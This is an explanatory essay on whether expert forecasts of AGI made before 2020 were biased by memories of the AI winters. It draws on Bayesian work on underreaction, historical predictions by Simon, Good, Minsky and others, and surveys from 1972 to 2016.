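# Were the long AGI forecasts made before 2020 biased by the memory of AI winters?

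## The claim, the rival view and what would tell them apart

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers have been guessing when it will arrive since the field began in the 1950s, and in the 2010s most who answered surveys expected a long wait. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, whose averaged answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. Ten years later, some industry leaders say that AGI is already here, and others say that it is a few years off. The gap between these views and the old forecasts raises the question of whether the forecasts were biased.

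One hypothesis is that memories of the "AI winters" biased the cautious consensus about AGI. These were two periods of reduced funding and interest after disappointed expectations, which historians usually place in the mid-1970s and around 1990. On this view, people who remembered those embarrassments, or whose teachers did, became wary of bold claims about AGI. They therefore assumed that progress would stay slow, and declined to extend the trends in deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) even as results accumulated.

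The rival view is that the long forecasts were reasonable given what people knew at the time. Nobody in 2016 could point to a method that led to AGI. The field's record of failed promises was evidence that a sensible forecaster would use. Good results in image recognition or board games were equally compatible with AGI in fifteen years or in sixty. Someone who holds this view can accept that AI then progressed faster than expected, because a reasonable forecast can still turn out to be wrong.

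Both views fit the same history. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concluded that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, in part because many had learned from the earlier excess of optimism. That lesson may have made them as cautious as the evidence warranted or far too cautious, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

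### What the forecasts were forecasts of

Grace and colleagues used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than AGI. HLMI arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked some respondents instead about full automation of labor, the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Those respondents put a 50% chance on reaching that point within 122 years.

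AGI is usually defined less strictly than HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. HLMI is much more demanding because it requires machines to do every task, not just most, and also to meet a cost condition. A person can therefore consistently expect AGI in 2030 and HLMI in 2050. An earlier survey used a still weaker definition of HLMI, a machine that can do most professions about as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues noted that weaker definitions should lead to earlier forecasts, other things being equal.

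A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or HLMI will arrive, and is best given as a probability for each year. The median forecast is the year by which a forecaster or a group gives a 50% chance of arrival. A median of 2061 therefore puts half of the probability before that year, though people tend to misread it as "not before 2061".

### Underreaction, with poker chips

The hypothesis is that experts underreacted, meaning that they changed their beliefs in the right direction but by less than the evidence warranted. Ward Edwards devised psychology's standard illustration of underreaction in 1968. There are two urns full of poker chips, one with 70% red and 30% blue, the other with the reverse. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips from it, eight red and four blue. How likely is it that they came from the mostly red urn?

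Before the draw the answer is 50%. This is the prior, the probability that a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Bayes' rule gives the correct revision, and it is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the red urn is the source, divided by its probability if the blue urn is. One red chip has a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, or 7/3. One blue chip has a ratio of 3/7, so it cancels a red one. Eight reds and four blues leave four reds, so the whole draw has a ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The prior odds were even, so the odds after the draw are also about 30 to 1, a 97% probability that the red urn is the source.

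*Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, a review of this research by the economist Benjamin, reports that most people say 70% or 80%. A single red chip would justify an answer of 70%, so someone who gives that answer after seeing four chips' worth of evidence has adjusted for only one chip's worth.

Edwards meant the problem as an illustration, but experiments with real subjects show the same effect. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments and found that subjects usually revised their estimates by less than Bayes' rule prescribes. The shortfall did not depend on the prior, but it was smaller when each observation carried less information. This matters here because one could argue that any one AI result of the 2010s carried rather little information about AGI. In *Conservatism in human information processing*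 (2013), the online edition of his 1968 text, Edwards gave a rough summary of such work: people need two to five observations to revise their estimates as much as one observation warrants. He thought the main cause was that people understand each piece of evidence well enough but fail to combine the pieces properly. An AI researcher with this fault would judge each new result correctly when it came out and still end the decade with nearly the timeline she began with.

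Benjamin describes such errors with a formula from the economist David Grether, which puts an exponent on each part of Bayes' rule:

odds after = (likelihood ratio)ᶜ × (odds before)ᵈ

Correct reasoning has c = 1 and d = 1. The person who answers 70% in the urn problem has c = 1/4. Benjamin finds that people mostly infer too little from evidence, so c is below 1. But d tends to be below 1 as well, which means that people also give too little weight to their prior. This is a difficulty for the winter hypothesis. If experts behaved like laboratory subjects, they should have been slow to respond to deep learning, but they should also have given somewhat too little weight to the historical record of failure, which would have made their forecasts less pessimistic. Another finding in the same review, that people may revise their beliefs less when new evidence points against them, fits the hypothesis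 better.

The claim also covers two other biases, anchoring and status-quo bias. Anchoring is keeping an estimate too close to a starting figure or a remembered case. For an AI researcher, the remembered case would be the last time colleagues promised thinking machines. Status-quo bias is expecting things to continue as they are more strongly than the evidence supports, and a forecaster can have it without remembering any AI winter.

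The results with chips may not apply well to AI. A laboratory subject knows what is in each urn and can calculate the likelihood ratio. Nobody could calculate how much more probable a good image classifier was if AGI was fifteen years away than if it was sixty years away. If good classifiers were bound to appear in either case, the ratio was close to 1 and the right response was to leave the forecast unchanged.

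Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AGI within twenty years a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 30 should raise her estimate to 77%. If she underreacts as badly as the person who answers 70% in the urn problem, she reaches only 21%. If the same evidence had a ratio of only 2, a perfect reasoner would reach 18%. These two estimates are only three points apart, so a survey of forecasts could not show whether a forecaster had underreacted to strong evidence or responded correctly to weak evidence. Most of the dispute about the old timelines is about the size of that ratio.

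### Wrong, unreasonable, or caused by the winters

People who call the old forecasts biased may be making any of three charges, and the evidence for one does little for the others.

As of December 2026, nobody can yet show that a median forecast in the 2050s or 2060s was wrong, because the date has not come and people dispute whether AGI already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition or a test. There is no generally accepted test. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, still expected AGI in two to three years when Kanchwala reported his views in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis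 Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). At the end of November, his successor as head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, still described AGI as a goal, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

The dispute extends to superintelligence. When Elon Musk declared in November 2026 that it had arrived, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there was still no car that could drive itself everywhere and no robot close to matching an eight-year-old (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). LeCun's examples bear more on HLMI than on AGI, since "every task" includes driving and housework. Even if Huang were right about AGI, the 2016 question about HLMI would remain open.

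Even if everyone agreed that HLMI had arrived in 2030, that would be weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecaster who gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 also gave some chance of it by 2030. She should be scored on how much probability she gave to what happened, across many forecasts. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance, for example, happen about 70% of the time. The remaining option is to check forecasts of milestones, which are narrower achievements such as winning a mathematics competition. Experts forecast dates for these too, and many of those dates have now passed.

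Whether the forecasts were unreasonable is a separate question, which has to be judged by what was known when they were made, because a reasonable forecast can still turn out wrong and a bad one can come true by luck. The relevant evidence is whatever a diligent person could have read at the time: published results, measured trends, the arguments of the few who expected AGI sooner, and the history of other technologies. The danger is hindsight bias, which Benjamin describes as the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how much we and others knew before it. Anyone looking back from 2026 can pick out the handful of papers that mattered, but a reader in 2016 would have found them among hundreds of others that led nowhere.

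The last part of the claim is that the winters caused the bias. Even if the forecasts were too long and people should have known better, the cause could be something else. Ordinary underreaction would produce the same result, and so might a survey question that respondents had never thought about. The memory of the winters may also have led people to make long forecasts and been a good reason to make them. Showing that the winters caused a bias requires comparing people who differ in their exposure to the winters and in little else.

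### What each explanation predicts

The hypothesis, as people usually state it, combines two explanations. One is specific to AI and its winters, and the other is a general conservatism that would affect forecasters in any field. These two explanations and the view that the forecasts were sound each have different consequences.

| Where to look | If winter memory was at work | If forecasters are conservative in general | If the forecasts were sound |
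|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans of the winters against newcomers | Veterans give longer forecasts | Both groups are too slow | People with the same information give similar forecasts |
| Forecasts made before the first winter | Shorter than those made after it | Too slow even then | As short or long as the evidence of the day justified |
| Other fast-improving technologies | No particular error | Experts are too slow there as well | No consistent error in either direction |
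| AI milestones with near dates | Forecast too late, mostly by veterans | Forecast too late by everyone | Good calibration, with early and late misses about equally common |
| Response to strong new results | Reluctant, with past failures given as the reason | Small steps in the right direction, again and again | Prompt, and in proportion to the evidence |

These tests differ a lot in strength. Longer forecasts after the first winter would be poor evidence of bias, because a perfect reasoner would also lengthen her forecast after watching a decade of confident predictions fail. Comparing veterans with newcomers is a better test, though veterans also differ in training and specialism and have careers built on older methods. If young researchers learned caution about AI winters from their teachers, veterans and newcomers would give similar forecasts, and the useful comparison would be between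 people in the field and informed outsiders. Defenders of the hypothesis who appeal to inherited memory should say so in advance, since otherwise no pattern of forecasts by age could count against it.

A long run of small revisions towards earlier dates can come from correct updating as well as from underreaction. It looks like underreaction because someone who updates correctly cannot expect to move her probability for a fixed event in a particular direction next year; if she did, she would move it now. But in the urn example, if the urn is the mostly red one, a flawless reasoner also climbs, chip by chip, from 50% towards certainty, and the history of AI is only one such case. A conservative reasoner differs in taking steps that are too small for the evidence, and judging that requires the likelihood ratio that nobody could calculate.

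Forecasts about other technologies offer a way around this difficulty. Many of them can be checked against known outcomes, and AI winters can't have influenced them. If experts on those technologies also expected progress to be slower than it was, general conservatism becomes a likely explanation for the long AGI forecasts too, and there is less reason to attribute them to the winters. If those experts showed no such bias, the winter hypothesis becomes more plausible.

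Milestone forecasts test the rival view most directly, because they are AI researchers' predictions about AI, and we can now check them. But a researcher could date a dozen narrow achievements well and still misjudge how many of them it takes to reach AGI. Good calibration on the near-term questions would make her long forecast more credible, but it wouldn't show that she had judged the distance from those achievements to AGI correctly.

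## 1956 to 1990: the failed predictions and the two AI winters

AI became a discipline at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Under the proposal, quoted in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, ten men would spend two months working on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The organizers hoped to make significant progress on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and improve themselves.

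Some of the founders thought human-level AI was only a couple of decades away. In histories of the field, Muehlhauser found two beliefs that may have encouraged them. One was that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. The other was that scientists would learn within a few years how people think, and could then build machines that did the same.

### What the optimists said

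Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, said in a 1957 talk that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for that, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and another would write music that critics took seriously. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 (Senator, 2026, *Implications for AI Research*), thirty years later than Simon predicted, even though chess is a narrow task with fixed rules.

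Herbert Simon's most famous prediction, which Muehlhauser dates to 1960, is that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon immediately went on to discuss comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do what it is relatively best at. Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. So he wasn't predicting HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than people at everything. But he wrongly predicted that machines would be technically capable of all human work by 1980, which would have been AGI on most definitions.

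I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, was more explicit. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. This assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he changed the date to 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. His estimate had gone from 16 years away in 1962 to 24 years away in 1970. Good changed his mind in response to slow progress, before the first AI winter.

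Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and lived until 2016. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine attributed to him a prediction that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article is unreliable in other ways. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely negotiate a straight corridor could travel about the moon for months. Minsky later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who gave a range of four to four hundred years. The earliest record of this that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981, so it is uncertain what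 Minsky expected in 1970.

The early field's reputation for failed predictions is based on little evidence. The collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined includes only five made before 1971 by the earliest AI scientists. Most early papers in the field gave no view on how fast it would progress, and sceptics may have had less reason than enthusiasts to publish a date.

### The doubters

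Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the Dartmouth workshop and was much more cautious. In 1961 he said that pattern recognition, judgment and insight were unusually difficult for computers and might require a different type of machine. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In the same article, though, he warned that people extrapolate in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, so their predictions are usually too conservative. Critics of the long AGI forecasts could have made the same argument fifty years later. Shannon evidently saw no conflict between this warning and his caution about AI, because he thought a basic idea was still missing.

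The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the fullest case against the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 RAND report. Muehlhauser did not expect much from a continental philosopher's critique of AI, but after reading the report he judged its criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus was criticizing the AI of the 1960s, in which programmers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. He often declared something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in that way. AI researchers hardly replied to him, and Muehlhauser found that when they did, they often misrepresented his writing. Muehlhauser also thought some of Dreyfus's better arguments resembled an earlier critic's point that translators have to use something like intuition because the elements of two languages do not match one to one.

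A careful outsider in 1965 might have recognised that Dreyfus was right. Muehlhauser thinks that he himself might have believed the optimists if he had studied the field for fewer than 15 hours and mostly talked to people like Simon and Minsky, but that with more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon. He admits that he cannot know what reading Dreyfus is like without knowing what happened in the next fifty years, so hindsight may bias his guess. Still, the doubts were in print and came from people with good credentials, so the early optimism looks like an avoidable error by some prominent people rather than the only reasonable view of the time.

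Dreyfus's critique also had a limit that matters for later forecasts. Even if the methods of the 1960s could not lead to AGI, that does not indicate how long it would take to develop methods that could.

### What went wrong technically

AI programs of the period mostly worked by search. To play chess or plan a robot's movements, a program examined the possible actions, then the possible actions after each of those, and so on. With ten options at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps. Researchers called this growth in the number of sequences the combinatorial explosion. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time, so faster hardware seemed to offer little.

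Donald Michie, who ran machine-intelligence research at Edinburgh, described the combinatorial explosion as the natural enemy of the AI researcher in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). One of his examples was the puzzle of covering a chequerboard that has two opposite corners removed, leaving 62 squares, with 31 dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares. Trial and error is hopeless, and even more so on a larger board. But the missing corners are the same colour, and every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. A person can solve the puzzle by noticing the colours, but no program could yet discover for itself that the colours mattered.

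Programs did well when people supplied such knowledge. DENDRAL, a program for identifying organic compounds, used stored chemical theory and data from two kinds of measurement to narrow more than eleven million possible structures for one ether to a single candidate. It outperformed post-doctoral chemists on certain classes of compound, but only because its builders had put in a great deal of chemistry, which was of no use for anything else.

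Other programs worked only in toy domains, simplified worlds such as a table top with coloured blocks on it. Understanding ordinary language requires much broader knowledge. If councillors refuse some women a permit to demonstrate because "they feared violence", "they" means the councillors, but if the reason is that "they advocated revolution", it means the women. Grammar doesn't determine which group is meant, yet a translation program has to get it right whenever the other language has different words for the two. Michie wrote that the knowledge needed reached into almost every corner of social and political life.

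Neural networks, the ancestors of today's systems, also had problems. A perceptron, the simplest kind, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons cannot compute certain functions, including "exclusive or", which should give yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, the perceptron must output no when both inputs are off, so t is at least zero. It must output yes when either input alone is on, so a and b are each greater than t. Then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

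A network with an extra layer between input and output can compute the function easily, so the proof did not rule out more complicated networks. Even so, funding for neural-network research soon dwindled to almost nothing, according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser cites. If so, funders treated a result about the simplest networks as if it applied to all of them. This is a better example of overreaction to failure than anything in the forecasts.

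### Long forecasts before the first winter

The earliest known survey of experts on human-level AI dates from 1972, and Michie published its results as a graph. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Muehlhauser gives the percentages from a table in Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*:

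| Years until computers show adult human-level intelligence | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 27% |
| 20 to 50 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 42% |

The shares total 101% because of rounding. The median answer falls between 1992 and 2022, or 20 to 50 years ahead. The 2016 survey's 45 years would fit within that range, although HLMI is a more demanding target. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, remarked that the respondents did not seem especially optimistic and that almost three quarters of them had not yet been proved wrong. By the end of 2022, the second group's dates had passed as well. If AGI did arrive in 2026, as some industry leaders claim, the people who answered "more than 50 years" were right.

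The survey is thin evidence in some respects, partly because the respondents do not seem to have been asked how confident they were. *Michie Survey*, a summary of the poll by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, adds that Michie gave few details of the method and may not have run the poll himself. Still, the survey shows that long forecasts were common among experts in 1972, before the first AI winter, so the memory of a winter could not have caused them. That winter is usually dated from the publication in early 1973 of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), a critical review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council.

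Disappointment began well before the funding cuts, so the survey doesn't show what experts believed before any failures. In 1966 an official American committee reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one. The US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Minsky and Papert's proof came in 1969, and by 1970 Good had postponed his own prediction. The Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill finished the main part of his report in July 1972, and he found that most people in AI and related fields already admitted to being disappointed.

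This objection is correct, but it leaves open a narrower version of the winter hypothesis. Experts made long forecasts while they still had funding, so losing it was not necessary to produce such forecasts, though failed research may have been. But the respondents of 1972 had just watched that research fail, so we don't need inherited memory or later embarrassment to explain why many of them expected a long wait. Some experts were also still optimistic. Lighthill received letters from respected scientists who thought that an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and more than a quarter of the survey's respondents gave dates up to 1992.

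### The first winter

Lighthill spent two months reading about AI and consulting people who worked in it. McCarthy noted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. Lighthill thought that automating particular tasks and modelling the brain by computer had some respectable achievements. He was much harsher about the robot-building meant to connect the two, and doubted that AI was a coherent field at all. He said the general reason for AI's disappointments was that researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion.

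The report became the basis for the British government's decision to end support for AI research at all but two universities, and the academic establishment's loss of confidence lasted for almost a decade. The picture is less clear in the United States, where the military research agency DARPA reduced its AI funding at about this time. The AI scientist Nils Nilsson, in his history of the field, nevertheless calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". A student who visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 found it growing explosively, and noticed only some years later that its simple demonstrations did not extend to larger problems. American researchers of that generation may therefore have learned caution more from technical difficulties like this than from any loss of funding.

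### Expert systems and the second winter

In the later 1970s many researchers gave up on general problem-solving and built expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules from specialists to one narrow kind of problem. R1, which configured orders for the computer maker DEC, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had a hundred expert systems in use. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with similar programmes. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

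The systems turned out to be brittle, meaning their answers became unreliable at or beyond the edge of what their rules covered. They couldn't learn, so someone had to keep rewriting the rules as the world changed. Senator adds a commercial problem that better programming would not have solved. A program that diagnosed patients well, for instance, saved doctors little time, because diagnosis is a small part of their work. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations overtook the specialised machines that companies had bought to run these programs.

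AI researchers had anticipated trouble. At a 1984 panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale described what some of his colleagues already called an "AI Winter". In his worst case, within five years the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse when its autonomous vehicles failed to work, the Fifth Generation project and the start-ups would fail, and researchers would be renaming their projects to avoid mentioning AI. He did not think this likely, and Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected government funding to continue.

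Much of McDermott's worst case then happened. The chronology *AI winter* dates the collapse of the market for specialised AI machines to 1987 and the end of new AI spending by the Strategic Computing Initiative to 1988. The original goals of the Fifth Generation project quietly disappeared in the 1990s. Grosz (2005) recalled in *Whither AI* that between 1993 and 1995 people in the field were still worrying about a winter.

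The panel is some of the best evidence that memories of failure affected people's expectations. McDermott said that the unease was deepest among researchers who had been in AI for more than about four years, as the winter hypothesis predicts. Another panellist, Roger Schank, recalled telling a sceptical colleague ten years earlier that he could carry out his plans within a decade. He hadn't, and he now thought that fifty years might not be enough. But the veterans' unease about the boom was justified, and McDermott may even have worried too little.

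### One failed forecast or two?

Muehlhauser concludes that the AI excitement of the 1980s was mainly about commercial expert systems, although people often count the decade as the second time that AI researchers promised thinking machines and failed to deliver. The collection of forecasts he studied has only three published predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extrapolated growth in computing power towards estimates of the brain's, and their predictions had little to do with expert systems. Even the business press was guarded. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened by asking whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough, but concluded that computer "thought" would need many more years to rise above "the idiot level".

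Some evidence points the other way. The Fifth Generation project promised intelligent computers. Schank told the panel about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-systems companies, and who believed that these programs held everything a person knew and were "just like a person". Such beliefs seem to have been common among investors and the public but rare among researchers. The collection may also have missed forecasts, since it contains those that were easiest to find. But a wave of expert predictions like Simon's or Minsky's would probably have left more evidence than this.

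If Muehlhauser is right, the record up to 1990 contains one major failed forecast of human-level AI, made by some of the field's founders but not shared by many of their colleagues. The second failure concerned the commercial value of expert systems. A later forecaster who counted both as failed predictions of AGI would give the historical record about twice the weight it deserved. Researchers who had lost grants or companies in the late 1980s might easily make this mistake, since the second winter was at least as painful for them as the first.

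## 1990 to 2011: how the failures were remembered, and how much they should have counted

Researchers who entered AI around 1990 joined a field whose founders had been wrong about thinking machines and whose industry had just collapsed. Few of them discussed in print when machines would match people. Muehlhauser knew of no survey of experts on the subject between Michie's in 1972 and one in 2005, so we can't tell what most researchers of the 1990s expected. Their silence is compatible with both long forecasts and short ones that they preferred not to defend in public, so it isn't enough to support the winter hypothesis, which is about what researchers believed.

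### The reasons researchers gave

Few researchers are on record saying that past failures made them cautious, and the clearest statements date from before 1990. Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* in 1982, "We're being whipsawed by our history." He said that researchers had locked themselves into ever greater exaggeration when funding was hard to get, and he now feared that a fad would create romantic hopes and then disappointment. McDermott gave a similar warning at the 1984 panel. Both men worried about what investors and the public expected, and neither said that the failures had changed his own forecast of AGI.

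McDermott had mentioned a different motive in 1976, when he wrote that AI had always been on the border of respectability and therefore of "crackpottery". Researchers with that worry have a reason to avoid discussing human-level AI, whatever they expect of it. The sensitivity lasted until at least 2012, when Müller and Bostrom designed a survey of their own. They explained in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that they avoided the notion of "human-level" intelligence because it provoked resistance, and the term "artificial general intelligence" because respondents would have associated it with a particular group. For most AI researchers, they wrote, general AI had become merely a long-term guiding idea.

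In a 1993 book that Muehlhauser quotes, the historian Daniel Crevier wrote that AI researchers seemed to have learned from the forecasts of the 1960s not to exaggerate, and that some older researchers warned younger colleagues against overclaiming during the boom of the 1980s. This is the inherited memory that the winter hypothesis describes. But Crevier was writing about what researchers claimed for their theories, and a person can stop making bold claims without changing her mind about when AGI would arrive.

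Other researchers said that essential ideas were missing, a reason that had little to do with embarrassment. McCarthy said in 1977 that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs", specifically "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that it would take five to 500 years. Minsky and Schank argued in 1984 that expert systems mostly used programming techniques that were 20 years old, and that real advances would have to wait for new ones. They had presumably learned this partly from past failures. If so, those failures influenced their forecasts as evidence should, rather than biasing them.

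### The AI@50 poll

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, for the fiftieth anniversary of the original workshop. The verdict there, as Bradbury reported in *It's a no-brainer*, was that developers still had far to go. The organizers polled the audience with wireless voting devices, and Müller and Bostrom later obtained and published some of the results. One question asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence:

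| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

In Michie's 1972 survey, 59% of respondents expected human-level AI within 50 years, compared with 19% of the voters at AI@50. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the field became much more pessimistic after two winters, as the winter hypothesis predicts.

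The comparison is a poor one, though. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* repeats two warnings from Muehlhauser, that many of the voters were probably college students and that some may have taken the question to include consciousness. "Never" is also a strange lesson to draw from the winters, since fifty years of failure might persuade someone that AGI is a century away, but hardly that it is impossible.

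The answers to two other questions suggest that the wording mattered a lot. The organizers asked when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and 44 of the 89 voters said within 50 years. On a similar question about the architecture of the brain, 51 of 110 said within 50 years and only 14% said never. Some of these voters may have expected the understanding to come long before the machine. But the large gap between the answers makes it likely that many people were reacting to the phrase "every other aspect".

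Five participants in the 1956 workshop also spoke at AI@50. They had seen more failure than anyone else there, and they disagreed about the next fifty years. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. Ray Solomonoff said really smart machines were not that far off. Oliver Selfridge did not expect human-level AI by 2056, and Trenchard More thought it very unlikely that machines would ever match human imagination. Minsky mainly complained that too few students were pursuing their own ideas. Five people are a tiny sample, but McCarthy and Solomonoff were clearly more hopeful than most of the audience. That is the opposite of what we'd expect if personal memories of failure made people pessimistic.

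### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of AAAI, the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel of leading researchers to study the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked them to consider the nature and timing of possible successes, including "human-level" abilities. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Grosz, who remembered the worries about a winter in the 1990s, and Waltz, who had published a forecast of human-level AI.

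*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarised the panel's discussions but gave no date for human-level AI. The panelists were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. One subgroup suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

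Only one remark in the interim report connects this attitude to the past. Horvitz and Selman contrasted AI with genetic engineering, where biologists in 1975 had to deal urgently with a sudden new power to modify genes. AI had progressed gracefully by comparison, they wrote, and its scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing, "given hopes and expectations over the years". They gave this as a reason for not feeling urgency, and the disappointing pace was a fact about the field that a forecaster should have taken into account.

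The interim report is some evidence that most panelists privately expected a long wait for AGI, because researchers who expected it within twenty years would probably not have wanted to reassure the public. The panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion is not itself a long forecast, since a person could doubt that one would happen and still expect AGI by 2030.

About five years later, the panel's co-chair, Selman, recalled in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings about risk had come from outside AI, and that the general feeling was that they were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". So the panelists may have been reacting partly to who was making the claims. Distrust of outsiders would produce the same caution as memories of the winters, and neither document lets us tell the two apart.

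People at the edge of the field were more willing to give dates. In 2009 researchers polled 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference for people working directly on general AI. According to Müller and Bostrom, the participants gave a 50% chance that a machine could pass the Turing test, which requires passing for a person in conversation, by 2040, and that one could do research worthy of a Nobel prize by 2045. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that 17 of the 21 were actively doing AI research, but that people at such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about timing. At another conference in 2011, 35 participants gave a median date of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence.

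### Forecasts from computing power

A few people based their forecasts on trends in hardware instead of the field's record. Moravec, the best known of them in the 1980s, extended the trend in computer power until it reached his estimate of the brain's. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) gives a modern version of such an estimate, in which the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Thirty years contain about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's brain has done about 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty. A forecaster might guess that training a machine to the same level takes a similar number of operations.

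Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, cited the exponential growth of computing when he told the AI@50 audience to be confident that a machine could pass the Turing test within 25 years, or by about 2031. Many of them disagreed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also extrapolated computing power. He was among the people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed about AI timelines in 2011 and 2012.

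The method's weak point is its assumption that software will be ready soon after the hardware is. Davidson estimates that computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable in roughly 2000. Nobody then knew how to use it to build AGI, so the calculation at best gives the earliest date AGI could arrive. Mainstream researchers who thought that basic ideas were missing had a good reply to Moravec that did not depend on the winters.

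Moravec's supporters could answer that researchers find or recognise the right ideas only once computers are powerful enough to test them. Selman later counted the success of deep learning as evidence for this view, which he called Moravec's "hardware hypothesis". The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He added that researchers had not anticipated the advance and that many had abandoned neural networks. In 2000, though, someone choosing between these arguments had little evidence to use.

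We can learn little from collections of published forecasts about what ordinary researchers thought of the earlier failures. About 70% of the 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser examined came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists (5), a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s (18), and people Kruel interviewed (23). Kruel's interviewees included a historian and a neurobiologist as well as AI researchers. The contractors who assembled the collection worked with an institute that one of the futurists had co-founded. Muehlhauser thought that people from the machine-learning community might have found quite different forecasts.

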